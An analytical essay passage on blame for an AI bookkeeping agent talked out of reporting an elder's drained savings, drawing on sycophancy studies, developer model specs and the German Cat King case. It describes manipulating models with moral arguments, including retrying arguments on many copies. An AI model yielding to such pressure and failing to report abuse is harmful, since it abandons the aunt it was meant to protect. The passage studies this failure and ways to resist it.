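The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls a friend who complained that most people lack the skill of accepting a conclusion, however unwelcome, once someone has proved it. Alexander agreed at first but later decided that this was a terrible idea. He had read books of fringe ancient history that convinced him completely, then rebuttals that convinced him just as completely, then replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that on such subjects, being convinced was almost no evidence that an argument was right, and that he did better to stay with the ordinary view. A person who follows this policy will also ignore some correct arguments.

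People don't have to find the flaw in an argument before rejecting it. If an argument is valid, they can't consistently accept all its premises and deny its conclusion, but they can still deny the conclusion and give up a premise. G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century English philosopher, answered sceptics this way. He was more certain that he had two hands than of any premise in an argument that he couldn't know it.

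The nephew's argument needs two premises, that a family's money belongs to each of its members and that taking what belongs to you is never abuse. Suppose the AI considers each premise on its own and gives it a 70% chance of being true. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. The withdrawals are not abuse if both are true, so the AI can't consistently remain 98% sure that they are abuse. It can keep the 49% only if it lowers its confidence in abuse to 51% or less, and it can keep the 98% only if it lowers the chance that both premises are true to 2% or less.

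Whether to reject the verdict of abuse or the first premise depends on what supports each. Several facts support the verdict: the nephew hid the withdrawals, his aunt never agreed to them, and she will lose her care. The first premise sounds attractive but is ambiguous. Families that pool their money do treat it as belonging to everyone, in the sense that they share it out by agreement, but the nephew's argument works only if any one of them may secretly take it all. The premise seems 70% likely only because the weaker meaning makes the stronger one sound familiar.

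A slaveholder could have used Moore's reasoning to dismiss an abolitionist. He too was surer that slavery was permissible than he was of any abstract premise about equality. But being sure of something is not the same as having good support for it, and he had reason to distrust a conviction that made him rich and that his neighbours shared for the same reason. The AI doesn't profit from its conviction that the withdrawals are abuse, and most people with nothing to gain would share it. The abolitionist also asked the slaveholder to notice people whose suffering he had discounted, while the nephew asks the AI to discount his aunt's. This difference is only a rough guide, since there are sometimes good moral arguments for no longer condemning something. Those who argued that gay relationships are harmless were right, but they could also ask their opponents to name a victim, whereas anyone the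 nephew asked could name his aunt.

### The bookkeeping case in numbers

Probability theory gives some idea of how far an argument should move an AI that can't find the flaw in it. All the figures that follow are invented, and "benign" means that the withdrawals are morally acceptable. The AI starts out 98% confident that they are abuse and 2% that they are benign, so the odds of benign against abuse are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, tells it how to update them:

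new odds = old odds × P(persuasive argument, if benign) / P(persuasive argument, if abuse)

The nephew would argue that the withdrawals are benign whether or not they are. Perhaps he would produce an argument this persuasive 90% of the time if they were benign and 60% of the time if they were not. The argument is then 1.5 times as likely if the withdrawals are benign, so the odds that they are benign become 1.5 to 49, and the probability rises from 2% to about 3%.

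Now suppose the same argument comes from a social worker who has no stake in the money and seldom defends withdrawals like these. If she is 10 times as likely to make a persuasive case when the withdrawals are benign as when they aren't, the odds that they are benign become 10 to 49, or a chance of about 17%. The AI should take her argument much more seriously than his.

| Confidence in abuse before the argument | Chance of benign after it, ratio 1.5 | Chance of benign after it, ratio 10 |
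|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3% | 17% |
| 90% | 14% | 53% |
| 67% | 43% | 83% |

The results for the nephew and the social worker differ only because their ratios differ. But the conclusion that the withdrawals are still probably abuse depends on the starting figure. If that figure is 98%, an argument needs a ratio of 49 to make the two possibilities equally likely, but if it is 90%, the social worker's ratio of 10 is enough to make abuse the less likely one. The bottom row roughly fits an AI that calls the withdrawals abuse in ten answers out of fifteen, if the split reflects its confidence. Two independent arguments from the nephew would be enough to change that AI's conclusion.

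The ratio depends on the listener as well as the speaker. If an AI is good at spotting bad moral arguments, few of them will persuade it, so its being persuaded is real evidence. Researchers can measure how selective models are in practice. For a listener in Alexander's position, who finds false and true arguments about equally convincing, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change. The ratio is also close to 1 if the user tried a hundred arguments on copies of the same model and then used the one that worked, because he would have found one whether or not he was right. The AI in the final conversation sees only the argument that worked and can't tell how many he tried before it.

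The calculation also shows what goes wrong in version D. The nephew's first statement of his argument might deserve a ratio of 1.5. The second deserves a ratio of about 1, because he is likely to repeat the argument whether or not it is true. An AI that mistakenly counted every repetition as fresh evidence would multiply its odds by 1.5 each time. It would give benign a 54% chance after ten statements and more than 98% after twenty, despite having been told nothing new since the first.

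What the AI should do depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on how confident it is. Reporting the nephew wrongly would cause an awkward inquiry and some bad feeling, while failing to report real abuse could mean his aunt loses her care. If failing to report is 20 times as bad, the AI should report him unless it is more than 95% sure that the withdrawals are benign. If it starts out 98% confident of abuse, an argument would need a likelihood ratio of 980 to make silence the better choice. On these figures, the AI should still report the nephew even if the social worker has largely convinced it that the withdrawals are benign.

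### What developers tell their models

Two of the largest developers have published guidance on what a model should do when a user argues with it. OpenAI's guidance ranks instructions in what it calls the chain of command. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, from companies that build products on its models, and from users, and the ranking determines which ones apply when they conflict. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-ranking messages influence how they interpret higher-ranking principles. This rule explicitly covers moral arguments as well as blunt commands to ignore all previous instructions.

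If the bookkeeping AI ran on such a model, the order to report abuse would outrank anything the nephew wrote. He could not change what the order means by "abuse", as he tries to do in versions A and B. He could still supply facts. For example, if he could show that his aunt had agreed, the order might not apply to these withdrawals. Ranking the order above his messages therefore does not protect against the lie in version C, where the AI needs to check the facts.

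OpenAI also applies the rule to the model's own earlier messages. This is wise, because appeals to consistency worked well on the models that Meincke and colleagues tested. Under this rule, an AI that made a careless concession about family money ten messages ago doesn't have to stick to it.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Models therefore probably still have to keep a user's moral argument from changing a higher-ranking rule.

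Anthropic relies less on ranking. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that the company generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in its Claude models. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be very serious, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". The document also lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. If someone presents a seemingly compelling argument for doing one of them, Claude may call the argument interesting but should still refuse.

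Draining an old woman's savings is not on that list. For ordinary wrongs like this, Anthropic gives Claude advice much like Moore's. If Claude's reasoning reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, including opposition to exploitation and abuse, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however compelling each step seems. Mowshowitz thinks that, more broadly, OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character, and that the latest Model Spec may have widened this difference.

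### Whether a rule makes yielding worse

A rule of this kind removes the excuse of surprise. A bookkeeper whose employer has warned her that relatives often tell moving stories about family money can't say she was unprepared for the nephew's. If an AI has had a similar warning, it is harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to resist.

The rule matters most on Rosen's view. Without it, that view excuses a convinced AI almost automatically, because the AI did nothing earlier that it knew to be wrong. If the AI knows that it must not let a user redefine abuse, notices that the nephew is trying to, and goes along with him anyway, it has done something it knew to be wrong. But an argument good enough to change the AI's view of the withdrawals might also persuade it that the rule was meant for liars and not for this nephew. The AI would then have broken the rule without realising it,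 and Rosen would have to look for an even earlier act that it knew to be wrong.

The rule matters less for Harman and Arpaly. If the AI is to blame because it cared too little about the aunt, the developer's rule doesn't make it care less. Breaking the rule instead shows a weak commitment to the AI's instructions, which could be a fault even when the user happened to be right.

Publishing a rule also doesn't make a model able to follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. If training never made the rule effective, the AI is like an employee whose company wrote a handbook but never handed it out, and its failure to follow the rule is mainly the developer's fault. The rule makes giving in to a user's argument more blameworthy only to the extent that the AI could use the rule in the conversation. An investigator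 can test this by adding the rule to the same model's standing instructions and checking whether the model resists arguments of similar quality.

Following such a rule is itself a form of deference. An AI that reports the nephew only because its developer told it not to listen to him does the right thing without grasping why it is right, which is McGrath's complaint about pure deference. Anthropic says that it tries to explain the rules it wants Claude to follow, which gives the model a chance to understand them. The aunt would presumably be content whether or not the AI understood the rule. If the AI must defer, Enoch's argument supports deferring to a rule that people with no interest in this particular account wrote in advance, rather than to a message from the nephew who emptied it.

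### An agent that never yields

Refusing to yield to moral arguments would be a bad policy for an AI whose own moral views were wrong. Suppose training had taught it that any large gift from an old person to a relative is abuse. An aunt wants to pay her niece's university fees, and she explains, correctly, that the money and the choice are hers. An AI that never yielded to a moral argument would report the niece anyway. Developers expect to have made mistakes of this sort. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic as expecting the constitution to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places, and to change in important ways.

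One answer is that someone other than the user can correct the AI. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 version has a new section requiring its models to support human oversight and correction and to flag any disagreements they have with decisions. An AI could hold firm against every user and still change when its developer retrains it. This keeps the AI correctable in principle, but it is slow and does little for the niece whose fees are due this week. It also works only if the developer hears about the problem, so an AI that refuses to change its position in response to a good argument should at least pass the argument on to the developer.

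The AI could also let a user change what it believes without changing what it does. Anthropic asks for something like this. Claude is free to reach unconventional conclusions when it discusses ethics, but should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour. An AI following this policy could tell the nephew that he has an interesting point about shared property, and then report him. Although the AI would be acting against its own view of the withdrawals, this need not be the weakness of will that even Rosen condemns. A judge who thinks a law is mistaken can still apply it because she believes that judges should not act on their private opinions of the law. An AI can likewise doubt that the withdrawals are abuse while judging that it should not act on a doubt which a user gave it an hour ago. The policy fails when the conventional behaviour is itself wrong, because the AI would continue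 it even after recognising the mistake.

Passing the case to a human avoids some of this trouble, because the AI can send the nephew's argument and the records to someone who doesn't stand to gain, instead of judging the argument alone. In the bookkeeping case, the order to report abuse already requires this. A report doesn't establish that the nephew did anything wrong, and he can repeat his argument to whoever reads it, so it is hard to see what the AI would have lost by refusing to give in. Referral becomes less useful the more often the AI does it. A person who receives fifty referrals a day will start approving them unread, and if the AI refers every birthday cheque, that person ends up doing the bookkeeping.

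It therefore makes sense to ask for stronger arguments when the harm would be worse. If a user wants a birthday cheque entered as a gift instead of as household spending, an ordinary explanation should do. The aunt who wants to pay her niece's fees deserves a hearing for another reason, because she is arguing against her own financial interest and people seldom invent arguments for losing money. The AI might still ask her in private whether her niece had put pressure on her. The nephew would need the strongest argument, because he is asking for the most and has the most to gain, and his aunt isn't there to answer him.

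Refusing to act can also be unsafe here. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking principles conflict. That is often sensible, because many requests are harmful only if the model carries them out. But if a bookkeeper does nothing because they are torn between loyalty to the family and the order to report abuse, the nephew gets what he wanted.

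## Whether the AI could tell good moral arguments from bad ones

A person who falls for a bad argument is usually to blame only if they could have seen that it was bad. A useful test of whether a model can tell good moral arguments from bad ones has to include arguments for right answers as well as wrong ones. Counting how often the model gives in does not measure this ability, because a model ought to give in to a good argument.

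### Pushing in both directions

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, ran such a test on nine language models, with 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones. Each question had two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a widely used collection of everyday moral scenarios with a benchmark answer for each. The researchers first recorded each model's answers without any pressure, then added a note before each question claiming either that experts endorsed one option or that most respondents had chosen it. The notes came in three strengths and pointed either toward or away from the benchmark answer. Combined with three sets of standing instructions, this made 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses in all.

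A flip is harmful if the model abandons a right answer after a misleading note, and helpful if it corrects a wrong answer after a note that points the right way. Kim and Flanigan compare the two rates with a ratio they call compliance asymmetry:

A = (share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful note) / (share of right answers abandoned after a misleading note)

A model with an A of 3 is three times as ready to accept a correction as to accept an error. If A is 1, the model gives way equally often in both directions. With the strongest notes and ordinary instructions, the results were:

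| Model | Factual A | Moral answers right before any note | Harmful moral flips | Helpful moral flips | Moral A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.26 | 48.6% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.43 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.43 | 49.4% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 50.3% | 38.2% | 36.5% | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 | 53.4% | 11.5% | 12.5% | 1.11 |
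| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 52.1% | 67.9% | 62.2% | 0.92 |
| Mistral-24B | 2.25 | 49.8% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 49.7% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 1.12 |
| Mean | 1.58 | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Models that knew more facts tended to have a higher factual A, but their moral A was no higher. Factual A varied widely around the average, and three of the nine models were slightly or clearly more ready to be misled than corrected on factual questions.

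A works like the likelihood ratio in the calculation about the nephew and the social worker. If a model changes its answer after a note contradicts it, the odds that its first answer was wrong go up by a factor of A. Even with a high A, yielding may be a bad idea. GPT-4o got 84.7% of the factual questions right before any note, so the odds that a first answer was wrong were only 15.3 to 84.7. Multiplying those odds by GPT-4o's A of 3.26 gives a probability of about 37% that an answer it changed had been wrong. Most of its flips on factual questions therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one, although it was the most selective model in the study.

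Asking the models to reason in a sentence or two before answering did not make them more selective on moral questions. Harmful moral flips rose from 37.1% to 50.7% on average and helpful ones from 36.8% to 51.0%, and A was 1.01. When GPT-4o could reason at any length, it abandoned 56% of its correct moral answers after notes about experts, compared with about 10% when it did not reason first. Instructing the models to judge independently of outside opinion reduced both kinds of flip about equally, harmful ones to 16.3% and helpful ones to 17.2%.

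The researchers also had a model classify 500 pieces of reasoning that had ended in a harmful flip. On factual questions, about 35% of them reached the right answer before the model gave a wrong one. On moral questions only 16% did, and in 82% the note had affected the reasoning itself. One model's reasoning was that staying up late to help a boss is common in professional life and therefore morally acceptable. If the written reasoning reflects how the models reached their answers, the factual failures more often resemble acting against one's own judgement, while the moral failures more often resemble moral ignorance.

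### What a coin would have scored

The models' moral answers matched the benchmark 50.3% of the time before anyone challenged them, and random guessing would have matched it 50% of the time. This undermines the main result. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random samples of the same set of answers, and the note contradicts the model in both. A model that gives way 37% of the time when contradicted will then abandon 37% of its right answers and correct 37% of its wrong ones, so A will be 1. A model with excellent moral judgement would get the same score as a model with none if the questions failed to draw that judgement out.

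To test whether ambiguous questions could explain the result, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed at the start. A on the moral questions was 0.94. But their sample sizes imply that the answers the models agreed on matched the benchmark only about 51% of the time on moral questions, against 78% on factual ones. The models agreed so often that they were evidently responding to something in the moral questions, but it wasn't what the benchmark recorded.

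Models have scored much higher in other studies. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports 78.0% on ETHICS for a mid-sized model without special moral training, and about 62% for a small Llama model. On Moral Stories, where the model picks the more moral of two actions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% in Huang and colleagues' study, though Qwen2.5-72B scored only 49.9%. The near-chance scores in Kim and Flanigan's study are therefore probably due in good part to how they posed the questions.

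Yielding to users can also look good when a model's starting accuracy is low, because a model that is usually wrong can improve just by changing its answers often. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that take pictures as well as text. Disagreement from a user lowered every model's accuracy on one set of moral questions but often raised it on another, where most models still scored below 50%.

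Kim and Flanigan's figures for how often the models changed their answers do not depend on the benchmark being right. The models abandoned over a third of their moral answers after seeing a note that gave no reason. They abandoned 41% of the moral answers in which they had more than 90% confidence, compared with 19% of factual answers held with the same confidence. This readiness to defer is worrying, but it is not evidence about how the models respond to arguments, because a model could be bad at weighing endorsements but good at spotting a flawed premise. The models are also old, and none is close to the strongest available.

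### Real moral arguments

Newer models seem to respond to actual arguments in a more orderly way, moving proportionally less toward positions further from their own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78 dilemmas such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model placed its view on a scale from 1 to 7 and then read a short argument for a different point on the scale. The models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when that point was one or two steps away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more steps away. Sonnet 4.5 did not adopt a position that far from its own in any of 157 trials.

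To check whether arguments for distant positions were worse, Wang and Koch had a model rate each argument's persuasiveness and clarity without telling it the distance. Distance had nearly as large an effect after they controlled for these ratings.

A recent model would probably not accept the nephew's conclusion in one step, because "abuse" is a long way from "family support". A patient user might get around this resistance by asking for several small concessions, each close to the last. But the distance between two views is not a reason against either of them. An AI that wrongly regards every large gift to a relative as abuse might be just as firm in resisting the aunt who wants to pay her niece's fees. Wang and Koch accept this, and describe the resistance they found as inherited from people rather than rational. Their dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the results can't show whether the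 models resisted bad arguments more than good ones.

Models can recognise good arguments, at least when asked to grade them. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had two of Google's Gemma models compare pairs of short arguments that people had already rated. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the smaller model chose it 93% of the time and the larger model 95%. These figures exclude pairs where a model's choice depended on which argument came first.

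De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then trained the smaller model to write arguments that it would rate highly, in the hope that a model that argues well would also judge well. The model became more decisive. Swapping the order of the options in a hard dilemma changed its verdict 6.6% of the time instead of 14.3%. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. It also got worse at matching fables to their morals. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied.

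This would explain how an AI that could find the flaw in the nephew's argument might still act on it. An investigator can test for this by asking a copy of the AI to grade the same argument, presented as an anonymous essay. If the copy points out that sharing money by agreement is different from taking it in secret, the AI had the ability it needed but did not use it, which would count against excusing it. If the copy grades the essay highly, that would support the claim that the AI could not have known better.

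*Challenging the Evaluator*, a 2025 paper on how models respond to rebuttals, found that better reasoning was more persuasive. It also found that models gave in more when a user offered reasons of any kind, including flawed ones.

### Training a model to give way selectively

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training, an early attempt to teach models to tell good arguments from bad ones. Two models discussed trivia questions, sometimes arguing for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one. The researchers then trained models to prefer replies that led to right answers, whether that meant holding firm or giving way.

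Training models to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion made them more accurate when users challenged their answers. Before the training, Llama-3.1-70B answered 73% of a set of questions correctly, but only 40% after a user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?" After the training, it scored 73% both times. On an even mix of good and bad persuasion, the average accuracy of three models rose from 49% to 64%. Models trained only to resist persuasion also rejected good corrections.

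Other researchers have found it hard to train models to resist baseless pushback while still accepting valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models with ordinary training against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections, while a method that rewarded better reasoning raised this to between 65% and 80%. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand baseless pushback. On fact-checking questions, the model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. Training for both goals together reduced the problem but did not remove it. Giving in to pushback and responding to evidence involved many of the same internal components, which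 may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other.

Some training methods don't aim to teach a model to tell good hints from bad ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four ways of training a model to give the same answer with and without a hint. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, which is unsurprising, since a model can meet the training goal perfectly by ignoring all hints. In training, the hint always came before the answer options, and most of the methods protected the model much less when it came after them.

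*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes the training that comes closest to what the bookkeeping AI needs. Models learned to weigh a source's stated reliability against their own confidence, and to follow the reliability figure over the source's prestige. An AI with this skill would listen to the social worker more than to the nephew. But these models read each source's reliability in the text, and the bookkeeping AI won't be told how often the nephew is right.

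Nearly all of this work uses questions with a known answer. Developers can write such questions about clear moral cases, such as whether it is wrong to secretly drain an old woman's savings, which hardly anyone disputes. They can't do so for moral questions on which thoughtful people disagree. The method also depends on how good the model's judgement already is. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their trained models switched answers when they already rated the new answer as likely and their own as unlikely. A model that rates a moral truth as very unlikely would not learn it this way, however good the argument.

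### Shallow dispositions

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless mainly by rewarding the better of several replies to sample requests. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that this produces shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of request, without any ability to decide which of these goals should take priority when they conflict. A user can then get a harmful reply by emphasising one goal. For example, he might claim to be a student who must argue a hateful position in a debating contest, so that refusing looks unhelpful.

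People face such conflicts too, but can usually stop and think about which consideration matters more. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone must choose between keeping a promise and preventing a serious accident. Her promise is a real reason to act, but a weaker one than preventing the accident. Millière accepts that people also fall for tricks that exploit such conflicts, especially when they are rushed, overloaded or upset.

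The nephew's argument fits this diagnosis well. He claims that reporting him would wrong the whole family, which sets the AI's aversion to harm against the order to report abuse. If Millière is right, the nephew's wording triggered one disposition more strongly than the other, and the AI never weighed the family's feelings against the aunt's care.

Millière did not find that reasoning at length solved this problem. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, sometimes noted a safety concern in its written reasoning but still produced the harmful text. In a test of the most effective attack techniques, 28% of attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

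Later evidence also suggests that much of a model's reasoning after it reads an argument elaborates on a decision it has already made. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three small models read arguments by other copies of themselves and then reconsider their answers. The researchers made some models answer immediately, before writing any reasoning. Among models that changed their answers, this immediate answer matched the final one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. When models changed their answers without reading anyone else's arguments, it matched in only 13% to 35% of cases.

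Despite these findings, models that reason at length may still be able to deliberate. In Batra and colleagues' study, a third to a half of the changes were not yet settled when the reasoning began. Huang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised moral accuracy from 54% to 61% when models could draw on several ethical theories, so at least some of the reasoning was useful. A few failures also don't prove that models lack the ability, since they regularly handle ordinary conflicts between norms, such as when they tell a user tactfully that his business plan won't work.

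R1 and o1 are also nearly two years old. Wang and Koch falsely told models that the models had previously given a certain answer. GPT-4o adopted the false answer 90% of the time, but GPT-5.4 adopted it 12% of the time. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. But *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) found that in several model families the larger versions gave way more easily when a user rejected their moral verdict.

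Millière himself sees promise in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. In early results it reduced both harmful replies and needless refusals, which is what we would expect from better judgement rather than mere stubbornness. His diagnosis seems right about many older models but more doubtful for the strongest current ones. Still, none of these studies shows that the strongest models reliably tell sound moral arguments from unsound ones.

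A direct test would use cases where the right verdict is clear, and arguments that are equally polished. Suppose researchers find 100 cases that an AI judges wrongly and give it a sound argument for the right verdict in each, then find 100 that it judges correctly and give it an unsound argument for the wrong one. If it changes its verdict in 80 of the first set and 10 of the second, sound arguments change its mind 8 times as often as unsound ones.

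### Exempt or answerable

Either result on such a test would be a problem for anyone who wants to excuse the AI. If sound and unsound arguments sway it equally often, and nearly any argument works, it can't tell them apart, and it would be unfair to demand that it should have. But that exempts the AI from blame for such errors in general rather than excusing this one. The nephew's manipulation then explains very little, because the next user might have had the same effect without trying. If the AI usually rejects bad arguments and accepts good ones, it had the ability to do better, and it seems answerable for giving in to the nephew.

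An AI that resists bad arguments may still be unable to tell them from good ones. When Kim and Flanigan instructed Llama-3.1-70B to judge independently, it abandoned only 0.9% of its right moral answers, but it also corrected only 0.5% of its wrong ones. If an AI like that eventually gives in, its error is better described as a failure of resistance than as a misjudgment of the argument.

An AI may also be able to tell good moral arguments from bad ones in one area but not in another. For example, it might recognize any excuse for false invoices as a bad argument but fail to spot bad arguments that appeal to family duty. It would then be to blame for its mistakes about invoices but not for those about family duty.

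Exemption does not necessarily end all criticism, either. An AI that anyone can talk out of protecting its client may care very little about her. On the view of Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, that lack of concern is a reason to judge the AI badly, provided its developer could easily have given it more. If other models of the same period have that concern, the developer probably could have done so.

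### Meeting an exceptional persuader

The AI's defender can reply that an AI able to recognize bad moral arguments may still have had no fair opportunity to use that ability. A sensible woman may be deceived by a con man so skilled that most people like her would have believed him. She can generally tell when someone is deceiving her, so she isn't exempt from blame in general, but she had no fair chance to use that ability on him. We would normally excuse her, or at least blame her much less.

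This shows that the dilemma leaves out a possibility, and it makes manipulation part of the excuse, because the manipulator's skill explains why a competent agent failed. The defender must show that the AI is competent and that the argument was unusually hard to resist. Suppose the AI rejects 97 in 100 unsound arguments about family money and accepts most sound ones. The excuse is then strong to the extent that the nephew's argument also fools comparable AIs.

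People may be poor judges of which arguments a model will find hard to resist. The argument about family money looks easy to resist because it depends on one ambiguous premise and ignores the aunt's care, but in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models agreed only slightly with people about which real arguments change minds. It is therefore fairer to compare the AI with other AIs. But if an argument that most people would see through fools nearly all of them, a shared weakness is the more likely explanation. That would again support exemption in this area, and the nephew would need no special skill to exploit the weakness.

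A persistent user can also defeat a competent AI. If the AI rejects 97% of bad arguments and a user tries 100 different ones on separate copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming the attempts are independent. Few human bookkeepers face this many attempts. It would be unfair to call the AI incompetent because of one failure in 100, but the search does not make the successful argument any better. The copy that accepted it was just as careless as it would have been if the user had tried that argument first. The case is different if the user studies each refusal and improves his argument, because the last copy may then face a much harder argument than the first did. This exception does not apply to Version D, where the nephew only repeats himself.

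People can also often plead that they were tired, frightened or in a hurry. Millière points out that AI systems are not subject to the same time pressure and mental load. The bookkeeping AI had no deadline, could have reread the records as often as it liked, and could have reported what it saw and left the decision to a person. In these respects it had a better opportunity to resist than most human bookkeepers would have. Its opportunity would have been worse if the company had made it answer immediately, without reasoning first.

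## Dividing responsibility between user, AI and developer

A company that makes its AI answer without time to reason deserves some blame for the bad answers, and a nephew who argues for a false entry deserves some blame for the entry. Their blame does not necessarily reduce the AI's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) ruled on a similar problem involving only humans on 15 September 1988. Two people had persuaded a policeman to attempt a murder, and the judges had to decide what each of the three was guilty of.

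### The Cat King case

*Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (Kretschmer, 2020) reprints the facts of the case from the judgment. R, the policeman, was easily influenced and in love with a woman called H. She and a man called P first convinced him that pimps and gangsters were threatening her, which made him her protector. They then used acting tricks, sham rituals and a pretence of hypnotic and clairvoyant powers to make him believe in the Cat King, a being that had embodied evil for thousands of years and threatened the world. R had limited critical faculties and wanted to believe H because he loved her. He came to think he was called to fight the Cat King at their side. They had him pass tests of courage, accept Catholic baptism and swear eternal loyalty to H, at first purely for their own amusement.

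In mid-1986 H learned that a former boyfriend had married. She decided, out of hatred and jealousy, to have R kill his wife. P tacitly agreed because he wanted to be rid of R, his rival. H told R that he had made many mistakes and that the Cat King now demanded the wife as a human sacrifice. She said that if R did not kill her soon, he would have to leave H, and the Cat King would destroy millions of people.

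R recognised that this would be murder. He tried to get out of it by citing the commandment against killing, but H and P told him that the ban did not apply to them, because God had given them the task and they had to save humanity. H made him swear by Jesus that he would kill someone, and warned him that breaking the oath would curse his soul for ever. His conscience still troubled him, but he weighed one woman's life against millions and decided to kill her.

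Late in the evening of 30 July 1986, R went to the woman's flower shop and pretended to want roses. On P's advice, he stabbed her from behind in the neck, face and body with a knife P had given him. When other people came to help her, he ran away, expecting her to die, but she survived. The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder. It sentenced R to nine years and ordered his confinement in a psychiatric hospital.

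### Why the error did not excuse him

R could not plead that he was defending anyone, because the florist was attacking nobody. He could not plead necessity in the ordinary way either, because there was no danger. But he believed there was, and such a mistake can help a defendant in German law if it meets two conditions. It must concern the facts on which a recognised justification depends, and that justification must be one that would have covered what he did if the facts had been as he thought.

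In the court's view, R's belief met the first condition but not the second. Necessity permits someone to sacrifice one interest only for a much weightier one, and German courts do not weigh lives against lives, however many are at stake. In an exam exercise from Universität Potsdam that moves the Cat King to that city, saving its 160,000 inhabitants does not justify killing one woman, even if the Cat King would have killed her anyway.

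Even if the Cat King had been real, R would have been wrong about a second thing, that he might kill an innocent person to save others. The court called this an error of evaluation and treated it as a mistake of law, meaning that R did not realise he was acting wrongly. Under the German criminal code, a mistake of law removes guilt only if it was unavoidable. The court found R's mistake avoidable, so it could only reduce his sentence. A model solution for law students, Freie Universität Berlin's *Katzenkönig-Fall (BGHSt. 35, 347)*, suggests that he could have asked a lawyer if necessary. It lists three grounds for a lighter sentence: the killing failed, he had made a mistake of law, and his capacity was diminished. Psychological experts had found him deeply disturbed but still capable of guilt.

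On this reasoning, as on Long's view of Othello, H and P's lies could have excused an act only if it would have been justified had the Cat King been real.

The rule about mistakes of law falls between Rosen and Harman. As on Rosen's view, someone who could not have known better is innocent. But Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, notes that courts set such a high standard that hardly anyone meets it for a serious crime, so in practice the results are often closer to Harman's. In Koch's example of someone who does meet it, a noisy child is keeping a professor of criminal law from marking exams, so the professor lies to the child's father, telling him that parents still have a legal right to beat their children. The father believes him and is innocent because he could rely on such an expert, much as Dora the bookkeeper could rely on the family's solicitor.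 R's advisers had no comparable standing, and they were asking for something he himself had recognised as murder.

Kretschmer agrees that R was guilty but thinks the court was wrong to ask what a real Cat King would have justified. If the Cat King had demanded that R destroy a painting, R's belief would have met both conditions, since millions of lives easily outweigh a painting, and on the court's reasoning he would have gone unpunished. Kretschmer finds this absurd. He argues that a secular legal system should give superstition no weight in either direction. German courts already decline to punish people who try to kill by black magic, and he thinks a belief in magic should not help a defendant either. In his view, R made no legally relevant mistake, and only his diminished capacity counted in his favour.

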